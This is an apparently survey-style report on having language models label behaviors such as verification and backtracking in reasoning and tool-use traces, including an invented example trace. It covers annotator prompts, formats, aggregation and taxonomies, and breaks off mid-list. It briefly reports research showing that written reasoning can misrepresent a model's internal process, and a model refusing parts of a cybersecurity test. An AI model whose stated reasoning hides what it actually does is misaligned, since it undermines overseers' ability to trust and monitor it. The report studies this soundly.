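# Using Language Models to Label Behaviors in Reasoning and Tool-Use Traces

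## What is being labeled, and why does a language model do the labeling?

Behavior labeling means reading the text a language model produces while it works on a task and marking where particular behaviors occur, such as checking a result or giving up on a failed approach. Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) use the labels to find out what the training changed besides the score. They often have a second language model do the labeling.

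### Rollouts, rewards and checkpoints

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a task. Models generate text with some randomness, so two rollouts of the same problem usually differ, and training generates many for each problem. A trace is the recorded text of a rollout, including the reasoning and any tool calls and their results. NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for its training software, likewise defines a trace as a detailed log of a rollout, and notes that many people use "trajectory" and "rollout" interchangeably.

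Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final result and not for individual steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model this way on mathematics, coding and logic. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that could run Python code while it reasoned. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with no separate reward for code that ran.

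Such a reward applies to the whole rollout. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) trained models to search the web and gave every step of a rollout the same credit for the result, whatever the step had contributed. Training can therefore make a pointless check in a successful rollout more likely, along with the calculation that found the answer. Researchers cannot tell from the reward alone which habits a model will pick up, so they have to examine its rollouts. DeepSeek-AI reported that its model had learned to verify its work, reflect on it and explore alternatives without anyone teaching it to.

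To follow such changes, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They can then sample rollouts from every checkpoint, label them, and draw a behavior curve, which plots how often a labeled behavior occurs at each checkpoint. A rising curve for verification suggests that training taught the model to check its work, but the strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the labels are.

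### An example trace

Tools make a trace more complicated, because the model no longer writes all of it. In the setup Feng and colleagues describe, the model reasons in prose until it writes a block of code. When the block closes, generation pauses and a separate program runs the code. That program inserts the result into the text, or the error message if the code failed, and the model continues. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

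The trace below is invented, but its failure is realistic. Feng and colleagues print a rollout in which the model called a function it had never defined, received an error, wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", and supplied the definition. The task in the invented trace is to find the smallest positive integer n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime.

| Line | Kind of text | Text | Behavior |
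|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning | If n² + n + 41 splits into two factors, they will show where it stops being prime. The discriminant is −163, so it does not split. | |
| 2 | Reasoning | Factoring is a dead end. I will test values of n in order instead. | Backtracking |
| 3 | Reasoning | First I need a way to tell whether a single value is prime. | Subgoal setting |
| 4 | Tool call | `print(next(n for n in range(1, 100) if not isprime(n*n + n + 41)))` | |
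| 5 | Tool output | `NameError: name 'isprime' is not defined` | |
| 6 | Reasoning | The function isprime has to come from the sympy library. | Tool-driven self-correction |
| 7 | Tool call | `from sympy import isprime`, then the code of line 4 again | Tool-driven self-correction |
| 8 | Tool output | `40` | |
| 9 | Reasoning | Check: 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41, so the value is not prime. | Verification |
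| 10 | Answer | 40 | |

Backtracking means abandoning an approach that has failed and trying another, as the model does in line 2 when it drops factoring for a search. Subgoal setting means naming an intermediate target before working on it. Verification means checking a result against a condition it should meet. These three behaviors come from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), although definitions vary between research groups. Tool-driven self-correction is a revision that the model makes because of what a tool returned. In lines 6 and 7, for example, the model reacts to the error message and fixes the call. This is not backtracking as defined above, because the model keeps its plan of testing values in order and changes only the code.

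Line 9 contains both a stated check and an enacted check. A stated check is text in which the model says it is checking or has checked something. An enacted check is a comparison, recalculation or tool call that tests a result, whether or not the model announces it. If line 9 had read "I have checked this and it is right", it would have contained only a stated check. The enacted check in line 9 tests only part of the answer, because it confirms that n = 40 gives a composite number but not that 40 is the smallest such n.

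Counting these behaviors requires first choosing a unit of annotation, which is the amount of text labeled at a time. The unit may be a whole trace, a step, a sentence or a quoted span. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as a single output of the model, with its reasoning, message and tool calls. By that definition, the ten lines above contain three steps (lines 1 to 4, 6 and 7, and 9 and 10), and the tool outputs between them are context. The first step would receive two labels.

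### Why people do not read everything

The obvious way to label traces is to have people read them. In this report, "human annotators" are people who label traces, and "annotator" alone means a language model that does so. Both work from a codebook, which contains written definitions of the labels, with examples and rules for borderline cases.

Large sets of traces take too long for people to label by hand. Zhao and colleagues had one model label 947,383 steps taken by AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps). Even at a minute a step, one person would have needed years of full-time reading. A researcher who refines a definition halfway through also has to relabel all the earlier traces, and each new training run produces more traces to label. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers at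 the UK AI Security Institute and several other organizations, recommend reading a sample of transcripts by hand but call reading all of them impractical for large datasets.

A short program can measure a response's length and detect whether it contains code, and Feng and colleagues tracked both at every saved checkpoint. But they had to use another language model to classify the code's purpose, such as calculation or verification.

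Counting words is an easier compromise, and the *DeepSeek-R1* paper used it. Three experts picked ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and the researchers counted how often these appeared as training went on. The count rose severalfold, which suggests that the model reflected more, but a word list is an imprecise measure. In the example trace, the only model-written line it would catch is line 9, which happens to contain "check". It would miss the backtracking in line 2, which uses none of the ten words. A careless search for "error" would also match the NameError in line 5, which came from the interpreter, not the model.

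Dubois and colleagues had the same trouble with a different behavior. They suspected that a model was refusing parts of a cybersecurity test, so they searched its messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but they found others by reading the messages themselves. Those refusals used none of the search words, and the phrasing varied between generations of models. This variation is a serious problem for behavior curves because reinforcement learning can change how a model writes as well as how it solves problems, and a curve of word counts mixes the two.

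A language model can apply a definition instead of a word list. Given the codebook entry for backtracking, it has a fair chance of recognizing "Factoring is a dead end" as a case, and of seeing from the surrounding lines that the model that wrote the trace then tried something else. It can also do this for a million steps. Its labels may still be wrong, and Dubois and colleagues say that such automated readers work best alongside human oversight and validation. People still write the codebook, and they need to label some traces themselves to find out how far they can trust the language model's labels.

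The annotator is easily confused with the "verifier", which in reinforcement learning is the component that scores a rollout and produces the reward. NVIDIA's glossary uses the term this way, and it is unrelated to verification as a behavior. The annotator describes what happened during the rollout, often long after training is over.

### What the labels are for

The simplest use of the labels is to compare models. Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. One possible reason is that Qwen already verified and backtracked far more often than Llama before training, according to labels on the untrained models' outputs. Jin and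 colleagues compared four models on web-search tasks and found that the models with more of the behaviors they were counting also scored higher. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the behaviors themselves, because they cover so few models and a stronger model probably does many things differently.

Researchers also use labels to draw the behavior curves. Gandhi and colleagues drew them for both of their models and found that verification and backtracking emerged in Qwen around the time its scores rose sharply, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Other papers have since adopted the practice. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), for instance, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to track backtracking, verification and subgoal setting during training.

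In other work, the labels determine what a model is trained on. Jin and colleagues had a language model read a large collection of search traces and kept only those that showed all four of their target behaviors, such as validating information across sources and recovering from mistakes. They trained smaller models to imitate these traces before any reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues used labels at an earlier stage of training. They had a model sort mathematical web documents by whether they displayed the target behaviors, then continued Llama's pretraining on the sorted text. In both cases, a labeling error puts the wrong example into a model's training data rather than distorting a measured trend.

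The most ambitious use is to explain why a training method worked. Researchers report a higher score, show that the model also verified its work more often, and offer the increased verification as the reason for the higher score. Some researchers are careful about this step. *Latent Reward Steering* (2026) proposes a way to steer a model's internal states while it generates text, and labels traces with and without the steering. It cautions that labels assigned after the fact help to interpret the process but do not directly show that the method controls the labeled behaviors.

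### Three questions about one label

Suppose an annotator has labeled line 9 of the example as verification. A reader may want to know whether the label matches the text, whether the text matches what the model did, or whether the behavior helped. Evidence on one of these questions does little to answer the others, and more detailed records do not answer them by themselves. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), makes this point about records: "Detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence."

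Human annotators who know the codebook can usually tell whether a label matches the text by reading it. For example, labeling line 3 as verification would be wrong, because there is no result to check at that point. If the human annotators disagree, the label is probably poorly defined.

It is harder to tell whether the text matches what the model did, because the text can overstate or understate the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the model's eventual answer. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could often predict the answer long before the written reasoning committed to one. In one case, the model went through all four answer options three times while its internal confidence stayed the same. An annotator could correctly label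 that text as deliberation and still describe something that was not happening in the model. However, backtracking and similar turns appeared about twice as often per step in traces where the model was less confident internally. This suggests that many of them reflect real uncertainty, although their timing did not reliably match the shifts in internal confidence.

The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a model does something without saying so. Late in training, the Qwen model that Gandhi and colleagues studied stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" after each attempt. It tried one combination after another until it reached the target. It was arguably still checking, but an annotator that looks for sentences about checking would record a decline in checking.

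Labels alone are not enough to determine whether a behavior helped. Line 9 of the example is correctly labeled as a check, but the answer would still have been 40 without it. To learn whether checking helps, someone has to add or remove it and compare the results. Gandhi and colleagues did something close to this by first training Llama on a small set of written solutions full of the behaviors, then applying the same reinforcement learning as before. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. Solutions padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not have this effect, while solutions that showed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Jin and colleagues found much the same for web search.

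These experiments are about training, though, and don't show whether a given check corrects a given answer. The literature is divided on that question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites some work arguing that reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing and other work arguing that it is often superficial and does not improve the outcome.

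## How does a pipeline turn a trace into a behavior count?

Researchers sample traces from a model checkpoint, decide how much text receives one label, write a prompt for the annotator and specify the format of its answers. A short program then extracts the labels from the answers and combines them into one number per behavior, which becomes a point on a behavior curve. Two teams that make different choices in these steps can get different numbers from the same traces, even if neither annotator misreads the text.

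### The Countdown pipeline

Gandhi and colleagues built a pipeline that later papers borrowed from heavily. Their test task was Countdown, a number puzzle they chose because it requires planning and search but little mathematical knowledge. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach a target of 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained each model for 250 steps and sampled four rollouts per puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1.

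To measure behaviors, they sampled traces at temperature 1.0, a setting that leaves some randomness in the model's choice of words, and cut each trace off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then answered four separate questions about each trace, covering verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Backward chaining means reasoning from the goal back toward the starting point, for instance by asking which number would lead to a target of 75. Each question came with examples of the behavior, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. GPT-4o-mini had to report how many distinct times the behavior occurred.

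Gandhi and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next token. This makes the labels more repeatable, but not necessarily correct. They then averaged the counts over the sampled traces. They report no comparison with human labels.

Qwen's counts of verification and backtracking rose with its accuracy around step 30 of training, when its responses also became much longer. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger untrained model, generally showed more of the behaviors than the small Llama but still backtracked little, so size alone did not produce all of them.

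The higher counts might have accompanied Qwen's success without causing it, so the team also changed the behaviors directly. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solve Countdown puzzles using only specified behaviors. One set of solutions contained backtracking alone, three sets paired backtracking with one other behavior, and a fifth contained all four behaviors. They then "primed" the models by training them on 1,000 solutions from one set before reinforcement learning began. This priming enabled Llama to catch up with Qwen.

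During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model primed with all four behaviors used backtracking and verification more often, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less often. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming set paired it only with backtracking.

The evidence that priming affects accuracy is stronger than the evidence that training strengthened two behaviors and weakened two others. Countdown answers are either right or wrong, but the behavior counts depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini's judgment.

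Gandhi and colleagues also applied the method to pretraining data. They used Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model, to annotate 200,000 documents sampled from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, and found that backtracking and verification were rare. They then used the same model to label whether each behavior was present in OpenWebMath documents, and built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviors and one with very little of them. Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after further pretraining on the other.

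This suggests that the labels picked up a real difference between documents. However, Qwen2.5-32B also rewrote every document as a question, a train of thought and an answer, and only the instructions for the rich set required the behaviors to appear. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from the rewriting.

### Which traces, and how much text per label

Some sampled traces are not worth labeling. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten base models, which have been through pretraining only. They tracked the share of responses that hit the length limit, because such responses are often repetitive or incomplete. Mistral-7B-v0.1 hit the limit often, and when the researchers read its responses, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages. A plot of average response length alone would have made it look as if the model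 was learning to think for longer.

The choice of problems also affects the result. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced Critique-GRPO, a training method that adds written criticism to the numerical reward. As background, they studied models trained with numerical rewards alone, and labeled only correct responses to problems that the model had failed before training. This selection suits their question of which behaviors accompany new successes, but it leaves few traces. For Qwen3-8B, the science test supplied at most 15, so each trace changes the result by about seven percentage points or more.

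All of these teams gave the annotator a whole response at a time. The annotator needs this context to recognize behaviors such as backtracking, which only makes sense in relation to what came before. However, the label does not show where in the response the behavior occurred unless the annotator also has to quote the passage.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) labeled individual responses but reported results per question. They sampled eight responses to each of 500 mathematics questions and marked a question as showing self-reflection if at least one response did. This gives a higher figure than the share of responses that show self-reflection. If a model reflects in 10% of its responses, independently each time, the rule marks 57% of the questions (1 − 0.9⁸).

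### How the prompt's wording affects the labels

Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, one prompt covering all the behaviors, whereas Gandhi and colleagues had asked four questions. They replaced backward chaining, which they considered irrelevant to their mathematics problems, with "enumeration", meaning exhaustively considering several cases or possibilities. They instructed GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and encouraged it to report any that were not on the list.

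Such wording can raise false positives, meaning labels on traces that lack the behavior. An annotator told to look actively for a behavior may count borderline cases, and the prompt contains no examples of text that should not count. The word "beneficial" also suggests that the behaviors are good and worth finding. Suppose 10 of 100 traces contain verification, and the annotator labels all 10 correctly but also labels 20 of the other 90. The reported share is then 30%, three times the true share.

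As safeguards, the prompt requires GPT-4o to quote an example from the trace for every behavior it reports and to return an empty list if it finds none. The quotes let a human annotator see what prompted each label, but GPT-4o can still quote an ordinary calculation and call it verification. Measuring how much the prompt's wording affects the labels would require labeling the same traces again with a neutral prompt.

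A constant rate of false positives would shift the whole curve up but wouldn't create an upward trend. But the rate may change during training because the traces do. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B responds to a geometry question with a clarifying question before training and with a full solution afterward. An annotator prone to false positives has many more chances to mislabel text in the solution than in the clarifying question.

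Verification and backtracking reportedly rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50% in Mistral-Small-24B, while verification and enumeration rose three- to fourfold in DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B already showed the behaviors often and changed little. The Llama result seems to contrast with the result on Countdown, where a smaller Llama barely developed the behaviors. But the two studies used different models, tasks, annotators and prompts, so we cannot tell from the labels which of these explains the difference.

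### Checking a model's labels against a keyword list

Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with a simpler keyword search. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, they tracked the share of responses that contained terms such as "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait" and "however". This share stayed low and almost flat throughout training, while the behaviors that GPT-4o labeled increased markedly. Either one of the two methods missed some behaviors, or GPT-4o labeled behaviors that were not there.

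The researchers read labeled traces to find out, and concluded that the keywords were at fault. Many of the labeled behaviors, they report, did not involve any of the words. This is plausible, since a model can substitute its answer back into an equation without announcing that it is rechecking. Their printed examples support the conclusion less well than they suggest:

- In the first, the model finds that its numbers do not give the required average and starts over. Zeng and colleagues present this as verification and backtracking without keywords, but the text includes "Let's try again", and "try again" is on their list.
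- In the second, the model finds the angle between two lines. They describe the solution as implicit verification because it recalculates intermediate results. The printed solution calculates each of these results only once, so the label is probably a false positive.
- In a third, the model considers several possible cases. The keyword list does miss this, but its words concern reflection and could hardly have caught enumeration.

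The comparison shows that the two methods pick out different text, but not how much of the rise in the labels was real. To show that, the researchers would have needed to report how many labels they judged correct and to read some of the traces GPT-4o had left unlabeled.

Liu and colleagues treated both methods as unreliable and combined them. They began with a list of 15 words and phrases, including "recheck", "re-evaluate", "double-check" and "think again". They left out "wait", which the DeepSeek-R1 researchers had counted, because it often appears without any reflection. Even the short list produced false matches. One response included an instruction to increase a number k and "check again", which describes the next round of a search, not a second look at earlier work.

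The second detector was GPT-4o-mini, which sorted each response into one of four categories: off-topic or incoherent, an answer without self-reflection, an answer with self-reflection, or Python code alone. The first category is useful for base models, which often produce text that does not address the question. GPT-4o-mini could recognize reflection that used none of the 15 phrases and reject phrases used in passing. It also made errors, mostly on long and complicated responses. The paper prints one disputable example, with the answer 492, that the keyword list would have filtered out.

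Liu and colleagues call the combination cross-validation but do not state the rule. If each detector filters out the other's false positives, a response presumably counts only when both detectors flag it. Such a rule reduces false positives but misses more real cases. It would exclude reflection that contains no listed phrase, which GPT-4o-mini was added to catch.

This also affects comparisons between models, because model families prefer different phrases. The Llama models often wrote "think again", while "re-evaluate" and "verify again" never appeared in the DeepSeek models' responses. A combined count can therefore be lower for one family only because the list matches its wording less well. This problem affects the team's main finding less. They found self-reflection in nearly all the base models they tested, including the one DeepSeek-AI used to train its reasoning model, and a strict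 detector is more likely to miss self-reflection than to detect it falsely.

### Constraining and parsing the answer

A program can't easily parse an annotator's answer if it is written in free prose, so researchers specify an output format. Zhang and colleagues ask for each count between a pair of tags. Liu and colleagues ask for a very brief explanation followed by the category number. Zeng and colleagues ask for a list in JSON, a standard format for structured data, with a name and an example for each behavior.

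The program that parses these answers needs rules for those that don't follow the required format. If the tags around a count are missing, for example, the program can record zero, discard the trace or prompt the model again. Recording zero is easiest, but it treats a formatting failure as evidence that the behavior was absent. Zeng and colleagues' prompt also invites behaviors beyond the four it names, so the annotator could return "self-checking" where the program expects "Verification", and someone then has to decide whether to merge the two.

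When each label must include a quotation from the trace, the program can search the trace for the quoted words and flag the label if they do not appear. This catches invented quotations but not misinterpreted ones.

### Four answer formats

Gandhi and colleagues ask the annotator for a count, so a trace with three separate checks should get a 3. A count captures how much checking a model does, but the annotator has to decide where one occurrence ends and the next begins. In line 9 of the example trace in the previous section, the model calculates 40² + 40 + 41 and then factors the result as 41 × 41. One annotator might count this as one check and another as two.

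Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only whether a behavior is present in a response. Their prompt asks GPT-4o for counts, but the analysis turns any count above zero into 1, so three subgoals in one response count the same as one. They then average these values and call the result the behavior's "contribution" to success, but by their formula it is only the share of correct responses that contain the behavior. A behavior that appears in every correct response, such as subgoal setting, would score 100% even if it never helped.

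Mixed formats record some behaviors as present or absent and count others. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied a method that prepares a model for reinforcement learning by rewarding partial progress. To see how it changed the model's reasoning, they had Claude Sonnet 4 fill in a JSON form with 21 fields for every rollout. Twelve fields describe the overall solution strategy, such as splitting the problem into cases, and nine describe behaviors. Seven of the behavior fields, including verification and backtracking, take only 0 or 1. The other two, self-interruption and self-correction, are counts.

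Their prompt also has rules for what to skip, which Zeng and colleagues' prompt lacks. For example, the annotator counts verification only if the model puts its answer back into the original problem after deriving it, and must ignore a "check" that is merely a step toward the answer. The solution about the angle between two lines would therefore not count as verification.

In the fourth format, the model compares two traces instead of describing one. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) proposed *OGLS-SD*, a variant of self-distillation, a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. They gave GPT-5.5 pairs of anonymized traces for the same problem, one from their method and one from ordinary self-distillation. GPT-5.5 compared each pair on five dimensions, including self-reflection, backtracking and premature commitment to an answer. They report how often it rated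 the trace from their method better, which was more than half the time on the dimensions tested.

An annotator may find it easier to say which of two traces contains more reflection than to count the reflections in either. But the result is only relative. An annotator could pick one method's traces 70% of the time whether both methods produce frequent reflection or very little. Comparisons also give no frequency to plot for one model over time, so Yang and colleagues went back to counting words, using seven markers of reflection, to follow changes during training.

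The example trace shows how much the format matters. It contains one verification, in line 9. Suppose the model had added a second check after it: 39² + 39 + 41 = 1601, which is prime. The table gives the result for verification in each format, assuming the annotator reads both versions correctly and treats each line of checking as one occurrence.

| Format | Trace as printed | Trace with the second check |
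|---|---|---|
| Count of distinct occurrences (Gandhi and colleagues) | 1 | 2 |
| Presence, once per response (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed form, with verification as 0 or 1 (Xiang and colleagues) | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison (Yang and colleagues) | No value by itself | Probably preferred for self-reflection |

The labels also depend on the list of categories. In line 2, the model gives up factoring and decides to test values of n in order. Under Gandhi and colleagues' categories, this counts as one instance of backtracking. Zeng and colleagues' prompt would probably also produce an enumeration label, because the model is now going through the possibilities one by one. Xiang and colleagues have no field for enumeration, but they have one for exploration, which means proposing a substantially different strategy, so line 2 could set both that field and backtracking to 1.

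### From labels to a point on the curve

The last step combines the labels from one checkpoint. Researchers usually average counts across traces, and for presence labels they calculate the share of traces that contain the behavior. One of these measures can change during training while the other stays the same. Suppose each of four traces from an early checkpoint contains one verification check. At a later checkpoint, one trace contains four checks and the other three contain none. The average count is 1 both times, but the share of traces with a check falls from 100% to 25%. If instead every trace went from one check to three, the average would triple and the share would stay at 100%.

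The share shows how widespread a behavior is, and the average shows how much of it there is overall. A paper that reports only one can miss a real change, and a reader who doesn't know which one it reports can misjudge the size of the change.

Xiang and colleagues aggregate in a third way. For each problem, they average each behavior over the rollouts and compare that average with the original model's. They then count the problems on which the behavior increased or decreased. Comparing within problems is sensible because hard problems lead to more backtracking than easy ones, whatever the model. By this count, verification, self-correction and backtracking all increased on more problems than they decreased on. The count doesn't reflect the size of the changes, so a problem where verification rose slightly can count as much as one where it went from never to always.

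### How the early prompts spread

Later researchers reused the Countdown study's categories and often its wording. Gandhi and colleagues had illustrated backtracking with "This approach won't work because..." and verification with "Let's verify this result by...". Both phrases appear in the prompts of Zeng and colleagues (2025) and Zhang and colleagues (2026). Zeng and colleagues also reused the description of the behaviors as departures from "linear, monotonic reasoning". *From P(y|x) to P(y)* tracks three of the same four behaviors.

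Reusing behavior labels saves work and gives the field a common vocabulary, but results that share a label are less comparable than they appear. The first study used GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, asked four separate questions, and reported average counts. Zeng and colleagues switched to GPT-4o, combined the questions into one prompt, and reported shares of responses. Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4o but went back to a separate task for each behavior, and added summarization and anticipation. They also gave the annotator the correct answer and asked whether each behavior had contributed to reaching it, which may make the annotator more likely to credit behaviors in correct solutions.

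Some of the borrowed material also no longer fits the task. Zhang and colleagues' prompt explains backward chaining with the example "To get 24, I could do 24 ÷ 2 = 12", which they credit to Gandhi and colleagues. The example suits a number puzzle like Countdown, but Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o apply it to graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

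## Where do the label definitions come from?

Researchers develop label definitions either top-down or bottom-up. In the top-down approach, they define the labels before reading any traces, often drawing on research into how people solve problems. In the bottom-up approach, they collect traces first, describe what the models do in them, and group the descriptions into categories. Both approaches produce a taxonomy, an organized list of categories.

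The Countdown behaviors form a short top-down taxonomy. It doesn't include restating the problem or arguing in circles, so a researcher who uses it can't measure how often a model does either. A longer list is harder to apply because annotators have to distinguish more categories.

### Definitions from theories of human reasoning

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) draws 28 "elements" of reasoning from several decades of cognitive science. Four are properties that any valid reasoning should have, such as logical coherence. Five are "meta-cognitive controls", which a reasoner uses to monitor and steer its own thinking. Seven are ways of organizing information, for instance by cause and effect. The remaining twelve are operations, including verification, backtracking and backward chaining.

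Starting from theory supplies distinctions a casual reader would miss. Li and colleagues separate verification, which checks whether a step or conclusion is correct, from evaluation, which judges whether the reasoning as a whole is on track. In the example trace from the first section, the check that 1681 = 41 × 41 is verification, while "Factoring is a dead end" is evaluation. The Countdown categories have no separate label for evaluation, so an annotator would probably label it as backtracking.

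Definitions from theory also do not depend on any one model, so researchers can apply them to people. Li and colleagues collected 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud while solving 30 problems, and sampled 450 model traces on the same problems. Every element in the human traces also appeared in the models' traces, but the models showed less self-monitoring on problems without clear goals or solution paths.

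A fixed list can also reveal that a behavior is missing. Context awareness (recognizing the demands of one's situation) was among the rarest elements in every model. A list built only from those models' traces might have left it out, and nobody would have noticed how rare it was.

The main risk is that broad definitions fit almost any text. Logical coherence, sequential organization and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts toward a goal) were among the most frequent elements in every model. The models' frequency rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.92. The models may reason alike at this level, but the rankings could also be similar because almost any readable solution proceeds in order from known facts to an answer. A behavior curve for sequential organization would probably stay high throughout training, so a researcher would learn very little from it.

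### Definitions from the traces themselves

The best argument for working bottom-up is that models do things nobody thought to list. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that two text-only models sometimes "visualized" molecules when answering chemistry questions, writing out a compound's structural formula to examine its bonds. None of the four Countdown behaviors describes this.

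Bottom-up methods differ in what they group and in how much of the grouping they leave to a language model.

**Contrasting criteria.** Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, induced a taxonomy from three reasoning models' answers to science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the responses and proposes criteria for classifying them. Each criterion pairs two opposing strategies, such as inductive and deductive reasoning. This step produced 4,057 criteria.
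2. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector, which is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups neighboring vectors. The most central criterion in each group represents the rest, which left six.
4. A language model writes a detailed description of the two strategies in each remaining criterion.
5. A language model decides which of the two strategies each response follows.

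The resulting criteria separated the three models better than the Countdown behaviors, each of which appeared about equally often in all three. Lee and colleagues also asked four people to judge 25 responses each. The four judges considered the analysis based on the Countdown behaviors reasonable in 51% of cases, compared with 92–97% for the various stages of the new method.

That gap is large, but a reasonable description is not necessarily an accurate label, and only one person judged each response. The compression also discarded a lot. One of the six remaining criteria is "Verification Focus", but none is named for backtracking or subgoal setting, so a researcher who wants to track those two behaviors through training could not use this taxonomy. The last step forces a choice between two strategies, even when a response shows neither.

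**Clusters of sentences.** In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) grouped sentences by the model's internal activations as it wrote them. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components at a time. They allowed it only 5 to 50 components in total, so each one had to capture something common, and they treated each component as a category.

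To find out what a category meant, Venhoff and colleagues collected the 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and another 100 at random from the same cluster. A language model read them and wrote a title and description of the function they served. The researchers argue that this keeps preconceptions out, because the language model names categories it did not choose. For one model, 14 of the 15 names matched a label that a person had written.

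This is a good argument for the grouping but a weaker one for the definitions. Another researcher who puts the titles and descriptions into an annotator's prompt relies on the language model's interpretation of each cluster rather than on the activations. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on models available only through an online service.

Chen and colleagues base their labels on features that distinguish one model's traces from another's. They start by giving a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, two models' traces for the same question and having it list the features that distinguish them. Llama then annotates those features in 40 more pairs, and a simple statistical classifier learns from the annotations to predict which model wrote each trace. When the classifier is wrong, Llama examines the pair and proposes more features. The process stops when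 the list has not changed for 20 rounds in a row, or when it reaches a limit on the number of traces. The models appear under code names such as "Omelet" so that Llama cannot rely on what it has learned about them.

The finished taxonomies distinguished Qwen3-0.6B traces from those of the much larger Qwen3-32B with 80–93% accuracy, depending on the test. In comparisons between models of different sizes, accuracy was on average 11.7% higher than with the Countdown behaviors. On one mathematics test, though, the Countdown behaviors did about as well at telling three mid-sized models from the largest. A list designed for a number puzzle seems to lose less accuracy on mathematics than on science or code.

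This method suits a researcher who wants to know what changed between the first and last checkpoints, because it searches for the features that distinguish two sets of traces. It is a poor way to describe everything a model does. If two models verify their answers equally often, verification does not help tell them apart and may be left out of the taxonomy.

*TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest procedure, which was to let a model label steps freely and then merge the labels by hand. The researchers split mathematics traces from two models at blank lines, which gave 6,897 steps. They asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest a type for each step without giving it a list to choose from. It used 162 different labels for one model's traces and 179 for the other's. The researchers then merged labels with similar meanings into 13 categories, including verification, exploration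 and problem restatement.

Merging labels by hand keeps people in charge of the definitions, but their decisions are not always consistent. In Belkhiter and colleagues' examples, "Confirmation" goes into the verification category for one model and into "Self-Talk" for the other. The word may have described different steps in the two models' traces. If it described the same kind of step, the merge alone would make one model appear to verify more than the other.

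The language model's vocabulary also shapes any list of labels it helps write. GPT-4o-mini's training data presumably included many descriptions of problem solving, and when prompted for step types, it produces familiar ones such as "Verification". An induced taxonomy can therefore contain the usual categories either because they appear in the traces or because the model learned them in training.

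### Definitions for tool use

Most of the taxonomies above describe a model that reasons alone. A model that searches the web also has to choose queries, judge sources and respond to the results. Jin and colleagues derived their four search behaviors by comparing successful traces with failed ones. They selected 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a strong Google model, answered correctly and Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered incorrectly.

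The analysis had three stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash first compared the two traces for each question and explained why one had succeeded and the other had failed. It then extracted the behaviors that had contributed to the success. Finally, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro removed duplicates, merged similar behaviors and kept those that applied broadly. The researchers reviewed the outcome by hand and confirmed that the behaviors recurred in successful traces. The four behaviors are:

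- **Information verification:** validating results across several sources and citing evidence.
- **Authority evaluation:** noticing conflicts between sources and judging which source is more credible.
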